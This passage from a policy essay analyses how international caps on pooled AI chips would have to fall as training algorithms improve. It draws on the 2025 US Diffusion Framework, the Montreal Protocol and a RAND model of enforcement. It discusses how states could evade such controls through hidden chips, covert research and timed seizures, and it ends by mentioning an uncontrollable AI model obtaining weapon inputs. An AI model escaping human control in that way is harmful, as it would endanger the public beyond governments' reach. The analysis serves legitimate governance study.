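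Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, and that includes the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7×, so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for changes the experiments did not cover, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

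Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. Most did not, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, that advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of the larger training runs of 2023, gives 352×. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

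The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose benefits grow as developers use more compute. Progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore come mostly from these two. The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but nothing compared with an ordinary transformer.

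Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a similar experiment that combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by 12× and better designs reduced it by 3.7×. Used together, they reduced it by only 1.57× a year. The experiment left out synthetic data and post-training, and scored the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions.

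If better methods save less compute on smaller training runs, caps would fall more slowly each year and last longer. Each time better methods lower F, the dangerous training run gets smaller, and the next improvement saves less on it. Suppose a new method saves 10× on a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its advantage changes with scale as the transformer's did between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. On a run of 10^24 FLOP, thirty times smaller, it would save only about 2.4×. A host with a few hundred chips would then gain much less from new research than a company with a million.

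But the experiments are far too small to show whether a new method would save less at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. The largest run by Gundlach and colleagues took about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can do in about 17 minutes at the conventional rate, and their LSTM runs used less than a tenth as much compute. The largest Dwarkesh Podcast runs, at 10^19 FLOP, would take one H100 less than three hours. Plausible values of F start at 10^24. Even a very small seized site could do far larger runs than these experiments, since 129 H100-equivalents can complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

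Some evidence suggests that g is not lower for small hosts, so governments should not assume that it is. Careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, because small models have less room for useless material. The later of the two Qwen models took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, yet it improved very quickly on its predecessor. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

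### The cap from year to year

If F falls by a factor of g every year, it is F / g^t after t years. The deadline and the useful rate stay the same, so the cap falls in proportion:

c(t) = c(0) / g^t

Here c(0) is the starting cap, about 12,900 H100-equivalents for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day deadline. After one year, the cap falls to 4,300 if algorithms improve 3× per year, 1,290 at 10× and 214 at 60×.

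| | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 12,900 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| After 1 year | 4,300 | 1,290 | 214 |
| After 2 years | 1,430 | 129 | 4 |
| After 3 years | 476 | 13 | Less than 1 |
| After 5 years | 53 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Years until the cap reaches 16 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

*Maximum H100-equivalents per host. Author's own arithmetic, using the unrounded starting cap of 12,860.*

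The last row uses ln(12,860 / 16) / ln g to calculate how many years it would take for the cap to fall to 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. At that point, a host could do as much with one unmonitored cluster as with its whole share of the pool, so pooling would no longer protect anyone. At the slower rates from the small experiments, this would take about 9 years (at 2.1×) or almost 15 (at 1.57×).

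A better estimate of the starting threshold, F, would add only limited time. If F is really ten times higher than governments assumed, they gain about two years when algorithms improve 3× a year, one year at 10× and less than seven months at 60×.

Governments could instead leave the cap at 12,900 and respond faster each year. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the time governments have to stop a host would fall to 30 days after one year, 10 days after two and about 3 days after three. At 10× a year, it would fall to 9 days after one year and less than one day after two. Better preparation could therefore keep a fixed cap safe for a year or two, but not much longer.

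The number of hosts grows as fast as the cap shrinks. If the pool stays the same size, then

n(t) = n(0) × g^t

The feasible arrangement in the earlier example needed 13 hosts for a pool of a million H100-equivalents, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 14-day deadline. After one year, the same pool would need 37 hosts if algorithms improved 3× a year, 121 at 10× and 726 at 60×. It would need more hosts than the United Nations has members after about 2.5 years at 3×, 1.2 years at 10× and 8 months at 60×. An agreement that kept 13 hosts would have to shut down two thirds of the remaining pool every year at 3× and nine tenths at 10×.

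Hidden chips bring the end closer because their number doesn't fall when the cap does. If every seized chip is usable, the pooled chips that a host may hold after t years are c(0) / g^t − h. With 1,000 hidden chips, a host could have 11,900 pooled H100-equivalents at the start but only about 3,300 after a year at 3×, and about 290 after a year at 10×. The allowance reaches zero when the hidden chips alone are enough:

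| Chips outside the pool (h) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 84 days | 40 days | 22 days |

*Time until no cap on pooled chips can work, for F = 10^26 FLOP at the start and T = 90 days. Author's own arithmetic from ln(c(0) / h) / ln g.*

With 10,000 hidden chips, the arrangement fails in less than 90 days even at the slowest of these rates. A cap can last for several years only if inspectors can find hidden sites of a few hundred chips, which are well below the size satellites can detect.

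### Banning the research

The most direct way to slow the schedule is to stop people from improving the algorithms. If a ban lowered g from 10 to 2, the cap would reach 16 in almost ten years instead of three. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could restrict work that makes AI more capable in general and leave narrower, safer applications alone.

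Enforcement would have to focus on people. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protections would probably be effective, and both have strong precedents. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

Even so, a research ban is much harder to verify than a cap on chips. Researchers can move to countries that do not cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of classified research too, and may have no way to prove that it is not doing any. The experiments can also be small. The MIRI draft allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. That limit is 10,000 times the largest run by Gundlach and colleagues, and sixteen unmonitored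 chips could do about fifty runs of 10^22 FLOP a year.

A ban also can't undo what researchers have already published. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas inspectors can repair chip monitoring if they find that someone has tampered with it. If someone leaks a method that halves the compute needed, every host's cap has to be halved permanently.

Some companies have better algorithms and data than others and don't publish them, so the threshold governments calculate from public models may be too high for some hosts from the first day. A host that is home to a leading AI company could put that company's researchers to work after seizing the chips. This is another reason the United States and China would need lower caps than other hosts.

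### AI systems that do AI research

Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Even on monitored chips, a request to improve a training algorithm may be hard to tell apart from other programming requests.

By late 2026, AI systems could do part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

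Agents with these success rates are still a long way from automating research. An agent that fails at half of its afternoon-long tasks needs someone to check its work and decide what to try next, and OpenAI says that people remain central. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and most treaties last much longer than that.

A modest speed-up in research would greatly shrink the cap. If research goes twice as fast, two years of progress fit into one and g is squared, so 3 becomes 9 and 10 becomes 100. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and generalists with strong records gave 8%. Tripling the pace would turn a g of 3 into 27 and a g of 10 into 1,000.

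Better algorithms could also make AI systems better at research, and those systems could then find still better algorithms. Each round of improvement would come faster than the last if doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles efficiency, and slower if it less than doubles efficiency. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below that threshold.

Many of those estimates assume progress of 3× a year. Assuming 10× instead would make runaway progress look considerably more likely. The estimates also attribute to research effort some savings that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting this makes runaway progress look less likely. Epoch AI's article is sceptical overall, but still gives a roughly 15% chance of a gain of around 100,000-fold within a year of AI taking over AI research. At that rate, a cap of 12,900 would fall to 16 in seven months.

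Shortages of data might slow such a process, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds none severe enough to stop it. Much past progress in data has come from filtering text in different ways and testing the resulting models. AI agents could plausibly do a lot of this without close supervision, and the test models can be small.

### If large experiments stop

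The best reason to expect a lower g under an agreement is that researchers could no longer test ideas at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small experiments but not in large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, and its value became clear only with much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, including legal ones, could therefore slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the benefits from them.

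The slowdown could be large. In their reconstruction, the improvements that work equally well at every scale total only 2.6× over eleven years, or about 9% a year. If an agreement left only that kind of progress, a cap of 12,900 would shrink only to about 8,300 after five years. The MIRI draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so developers could no longer benefit from ever-larger runs.

That is the most hopeful reading of experiments with very small models. A limit of 10^24 FLOP also restricts research little, since it is 100,000 times the size of the largest runs in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment. Researchers could still improve data and post-training below the limit and use the pool's own models to generate synthetic data. An agreement that stopped large runs but left research otherwise free might bring g down from 10 to perhaps 3 or 5. Getting it close to 1 would probably take an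 effective research ban as well.

A low measured rate of progress could also be falsely reassuring. While large runs are illegal, promising ideas that nobody has tried at scale would accumulate. A host that seized its chips could try all of these ideas, and the ones that worked would lower its threshold at once. Inspectors could not foresee this drop, because they could measure progress only on the small runs the agreement still allowed.

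## Writing caps into rules and revising them

The US has already written country caps on AI chips into law. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The Trump administration never enforced the limits and repealed them in November 2026. They were export controls rather than protection against a seizure, but they are the closest existing model for drafting a country cap.

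### The American country caps of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sorted countries into three groups in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed almost completely cut off. Each of the remaining countries, more than a hundred, got a quota.

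The quota was 790 million units of Total Processing Performance (peak speed multiplied by number of bits). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the equivalent as about 50,000 H100s. About 5,600 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips would also fill it. The quota covered everything installed up to the end of 2027. A government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests could have its quota doubled. The Bureau would refuse licences to any country that had used up its quota.

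The count had gaps that would matter a great deal in a cap meant to guard against seizure. It left out chips exported before 2025. It also left out orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, because the Bureau counted only licensed chips and these orders needed no licence. It dropped chips that were lost, damaged or resold. That is reasonable in a trade rule, but a host could be hiding a chip it reports as lost, so an agreement should keep counting the chip until inspectors establish what happened to it.

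A company that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved as meeting its security standards could install about 40,000 H100s in a given country at the start of 2025, with the limit rising in steps to about 320,000 in 2027. According to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these chips did not count against the country's quota. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance.

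Companies based in the United States or an allied country could instead apply for a single worldwide approval. They then had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The Bureau set the quotas mainly because exported chips might end up with China or another adversary. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips that they could not import directly. The Bureau also wanted American companies to keep their lead, and it wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread abroad. It set the company allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

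### Objections and repeal

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the rule implied a two-tiered world in which a few countries dominated the rest, and warned that it might backfire. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* said countries in the middle group might drift out of American control and turn to open-source models. American chip buyers and several partner governments also protested.

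Supporters thought the quotas would pull countries closer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that companies in the middle group would have a reason to cut ties to Chinese technology, because doing so could qualify them for more chips.

Both sides were arguing about whether buyers could get chips elsewhere. A cap set by one exporting country depends on that, but it would matter much less under a treaty that included both the United States and China. The complaint about unequal treatment would still apply if the treaty exempted the two leading powers.

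On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the regulations themselves had not changed, although officials had been told not to enforce them. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for the next 18 months. The Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

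The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the change, reported that it removed the country quotas and the caps on approved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the replacement rules. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. They also need one if a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or about 760 H100s.

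That last threshold counts linked data centres together, which stops an operator from splitting the work among several sites. In 90 days, 760 H100s could complete about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even a cautious danger threshold. But the rule limits what Chinese customers can rent, and a host that seized a data centre would have all of its chips.

### Testing the quotas

The 2025 allowances would not have met an insufficiency standard at 10^26 FLOP, for which the 90-day cap is 12,900 H100-equivalents.

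| Chips in one country | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country quota | 50,000 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 23 days |
| Country quota, doubled by agreement | 100,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 12 days |
| One approved company at its 2027 limit | 320,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3.6 days |
| Country quota and three such companies | 1,010,000 | 7.9 × 10^27 | 28 hours |

*Author's own arithmetic, at 10^15 FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, with every chip usable.*

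If the true threshold were 10^27 FLOP, the cap would be 129,000. The country quota would fall below that even after doubling, but the company allowances would still exceed it. The 7% limit is no stricter in practice. The five American companies that owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 together had about 14 million H100-equivalents, so they could have put about a million in one country.

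It would be unfair to call this a mistake, because the Bureau wanted countries in the middle group to be able to train any model "short of the frontier" and was not trying to make a seizure harmless. It treated seizure as a security problem for companies. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, required an approved company to "have procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips". Its data centres also needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. These measures might stop thieves but would not stop the host country's army.

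The same rule did treat models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as dangerous. It required a licence to export their unpublished weights, and the Bureau expected such models to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. Approved companies also needed permission to train one outside the United States and its allies. The quotas therefore gave many countries enough hardware to train such a model, and only the rules on use prohibited it. Those rules would not restrain a government that seized the chips, because it would already have stopped following them.

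A bigger problem for anyone copying the design is that the company allowances rose eightfold in two years because they followed the size of the largest clusters. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the danger threshold falls ninefold over the same period. At the start of 2025, a seized company site at its limit would have needed 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. By early 2027, it would have needed less than 10 hours to train an equally capable model.

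### A limit tied to sales

A later American rule used a percentage instead of absolute numbers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China and Macau. One condition, in the text on the Federal Register site, was that total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.

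If American customers buy a million H100-equivalents of an eligible chip, China may buy 500,000, which could complete 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If American sales double, China's limit doubles too, regardless of what happens to the danger threshold. The limit also applies separately to each product, so each additional eligible chip model brings a new allowance.

The ratio protects an American lead by limiting China's purchases of each product to a third of the two countries' total, the same share that the European arms treaty allowed a single state. Like the treaty's limit, the ratio can't protect against a danger that depends on absolute numbers.

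### How long each cap has to last

A cap against seizure has to fall as algorithms improve, and each cap must stay safe until hosts have complied with the next one. If governments review the cap once a year and then give hosts six months to remove surplus chips, a cap set today must still be safe in 18 months.

If *R* is the time between reviews and *D* is the time allowed for removal, both in years, the cap to set today is

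c(0) / g^(R + D)

If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls 3× a year, allowing for 18 months of progress lowers a cap of 12,900 chips to 12,900 / 3^1.5, or about 2,500. If governments kept the cap at 12,900, a host that still had all its chips after 18 months would need only 17 days to train a dangerous model instead of 90.

| Review and removal times | Cap at 3× a year | Cap at 10× a year |
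|---|---:|---:|
| Review every 3 months, 3 months to remove chips | 7,420 | 4,070 |
| Review every 6 months, 6 months to remove chips | 4,290 | 1,290 |
| Review every year, 6 months to remove chips | 2,470 | 407 |
| Review every 4 years, 1 year to remove chips | 53 | Less than 1 |

*Maximum H100-equivalents per host, for a starting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day deadline. Author's own arithmetic from the unrounded cap of 12,860.*

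Old data add to the delay. If the evidence behind the threshold estimate is already six months old, the cap has to cover two years and falls to 1,430 at 3× a year.

Slow procedures also increase the number of hosts a pool needs. The earlier example, a pool of a million H100-equivalents with a 14-day deadline, needed 13 hosts. At 3× a year, with yearly reviews and six months for removal, it needs 63 from the first day. Governments could keep 13 hosts only by starting with a pool of about 207,000 H100-equivalents.

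### A schedule written in advance

Governments can avoid some of this loss by fixing a series of cuts when they sign. Hosts then know years ahead how many chips they may hold on each date, and can remove the surplus before the new cap applies. The cap therefore no longer has to be set lower to allow for removal time. With yearly steps at 3×, the first cap can be 4,290 instead of 2,470. With monthly steps, it can be about 11,700, since each cap has to last only a month.

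A schedule also needs no further vote, which may be its main attraction. Governments may find it easier to accept cuts several years away than to agree on each one at the time.

The schedule's weakness is that somebody has to guess the rate of progress beforehand. Suppose the schedule assumes 3× a year and the true rate is 10×. After two years, each host may hold 1,430 H100-equivalents when the safe number is 129, and a seizure would succeed in about eight days. If the schedule instead assumes faster progress than actually occurs, hosts will probably notice that they are giving up useful chips unnecessarily.

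The 2025 framework also had a schedule, but it set no numbers for 2028 or later. The Bureau promised to review the allowances every year with three other departments. An agreement that set falling caps this way would need to specify what happens if a review fails. Keeping the last number is the natural choice for a trade quota, but here it would be dangerous because the caps would stop falling.

### An expert body

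A technical body could correct the schedule much faster than governments could renegotiate it. If a leaked training method halved the compute needed for a dangerous model, the body could halve every cap within days, although removing the chips would still take months. Its staff could also study unpublished methods that companies would not want to show to foreign diplomats.

Such a body would decide how much valuable hardware each country may keep. Governments would probably be as reluctant to allow this as the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission was with atomic quotas in the 1940s. They might accept a body that could lower caps but not raise them, and could lower them by no more than half before the parties met to confirm the cut.

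A host told to give up half its chips will want to know why, but if the body explains fully, every other host might learn how to train a dangerous model with half the compute. The body could instead show the evidence to a few scientists nominated by the hosts, though each extra reader increases the risk of a leak.

### The Montreal Protocol

The parties could also vote on each change. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, has a well-tested procedure for this. Adjustments tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty and bind every party. Amendments can add new chemicals, but they bind only the countries that ratify them.

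The procedure starts with Article 6, which requires the parties to assess the control measures at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels convene at least a year before each assessment and have a year to report.

Under Article 2, paragraph 9, the treaty's secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision doesn't need approval from national parliaments and takes effect six months after the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty's records) notifies the parties, unless they choose a different date.

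Governments used this procedure quickly. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In June 1990, the parties replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect in March 1991. In November 1992, they moved the deadline to 1996, and that change took effect in September 1993.

Lowering a cap on chips could be treated as an adjustment, so no country could escape a cut by declining to ratify it. The drafters would need to define "AI chip" broadly at the start, because adding a new kind of hardware by amendment could take years. The double majority could require a majority of hosts and a majority of non-hosts. No single host could then block a cut, whereas the United States or China could under the MIRI draft. But either country might refuse to join an agreement that took away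 its veto.

Six months' notice and six months before entry into force add up to a year, during which the danger threshold falls to a third of its value at 3× a year and to a tenth at 10×. A chip agreement would need to shorten each period to something closer to one month. Governments could start removing chips as soon as a proposal circulated, while the procedure was still under way.

The Montreal Protocol also required less than a falling chip cap would. It limited how much of each chemical countries produced and consumed each year, but people could keep using the equipment they had, such as refrigerators. Companies had substitutes to sell. A falling chip cap applies to hardware people already own and use, so each cut is much more like disarmament than a limit on production.

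The three methods work best together. The treaty could contain a schedule that lowers the cap every month unless the parties vote to slow the cuts, and a technical body could make limited emergency cuts. The cap would then keep falling when the parties disagree, rather than staying too high as it would if every cut needed a vote.

### What happens to the surplus chips

A host that must cut its stock from 4,290 H100-equivalents to 1,430 has to give up 2,860, worth about $89 million at 2025 prices. It can send them abroad, switch them off or destroy them.

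Sending the chips abroad seems the least wasteful option, but only new hosts can take them, because the other hosts' caps are falling at the same time and leave no room. The 13-host example would need 24 more hosts in the first year at 3×, each with a finished data centre and the trust of the other parties.

Switching chips off is quick, and they can be used again if the threshold turns out to be higher than governments thought. But because they can be restarted, as Iran's stored centrifuges could be, switching them off is weak protection, and they still have to count towards the host's cap. Inspectors could remove power supplies and network equipment to delay a restart, but a host could secretly buy replacements.

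Destruction is the only one of the three that permanently lowers what a host can seize. Inspectors can check serial numbers against the register and watch the chips being shredded. They also need to confirm that the chips are genuine and working, because a host could hand over broken or counterfeit ones and keep the working ones. For a pool of a million H100-equivalents with a fixed number of hosts, the first year's cut at 3× would destroy about 667,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $21 billion at 2025 prices. Normal retirement would cover only part of the two-thirds cut, since about a fifth of the chips would leave service each year if chips last five years.

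Six months is probably enough time for the physical work, since the MIRI draft allows 120 days for the initial move of chips into monitored sites. Resistance from the hosts is more likely to cause delay.

A host loses the data centre's income and computing services that its hospitals, companies and ministries may depend on. It must accept an estimate of the danger threshold that it may not be able to check. It may also suspect that other hosts are delaying, or that a country with better secret algorithms is pushing for cuts that hurt everyone else more. Refusing to ship chips by the due date looks much less serious than expelling inspectors, so a host could test the others' resolve at little risk.

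A seizure is also most attractive to the host in the days before a cut. The host still has its old allowance, algorithms have improved since governments set it, and the host will have fewer chips if it waits. Monthly removals would reduce this temptation compared with a single large removal at the end of six months. Other governments should treat a missed removal date as an early warning and prepare to respond.

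Payment would help with the financial loss. The Montreal Protocol's parties set up a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, and a similar fund could buy surplus chips at their market value. Payment would do little for a host that wants the chips for security reasons.

### When falling costs outrun enforcement

Even a well-designed schedule may only delay the failure of enforcement. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models actors who each compare the value of a dangerous AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, but the number of such actors that other governments will tolerate does not grow to match. The gap between the two numbers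 is the enforcement burden, and the controls fail if it exceeds what the enforcing governments can sustain.

Controls can therefore weaken without anyone relaxing them. A hypothetical example, not taken from RAND, shows how quickly. Suppose two governments would seize their chips at today's cost, each tenfold fall in cost triples the number that would, and the other parties can deter at most 20. Enforcement then fails after about 2.1 years if costs fall tenfold a year, or about 4.4 years if they fall threefold a year.

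Raising the cost of a dangerous model tenfold, for example with a lower cap, adds one year if that cost falls 10× a year and about two years if it falls 3× a year. Tripling the number of governments that the others can deter adds the same amount of time. Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access gain a limited period but may not contain a capability permanently. Failure is not inevitable in the model, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence some of them.

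Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. This counts against spreading the pool over hundreds of hosts, since each one needs its own inspectors and rehearsed response. Controls on chip production look better by this measure because a handful of factories supply everyone, but these controls can't remove chips that a host already has.

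Sytsma thinks governments should use the time to protect the steps between having a capability and doing harm with it. For instance, a state that wants to use an AI model to make a biological weapon still needs laboratories and materials, and these may remain scarce after the model is easy to train. This is good advice for preventing misuse by people, but it offers much less protection against a model that nobody can control, which might obtain such inputs in ways that governments did not anticipate.
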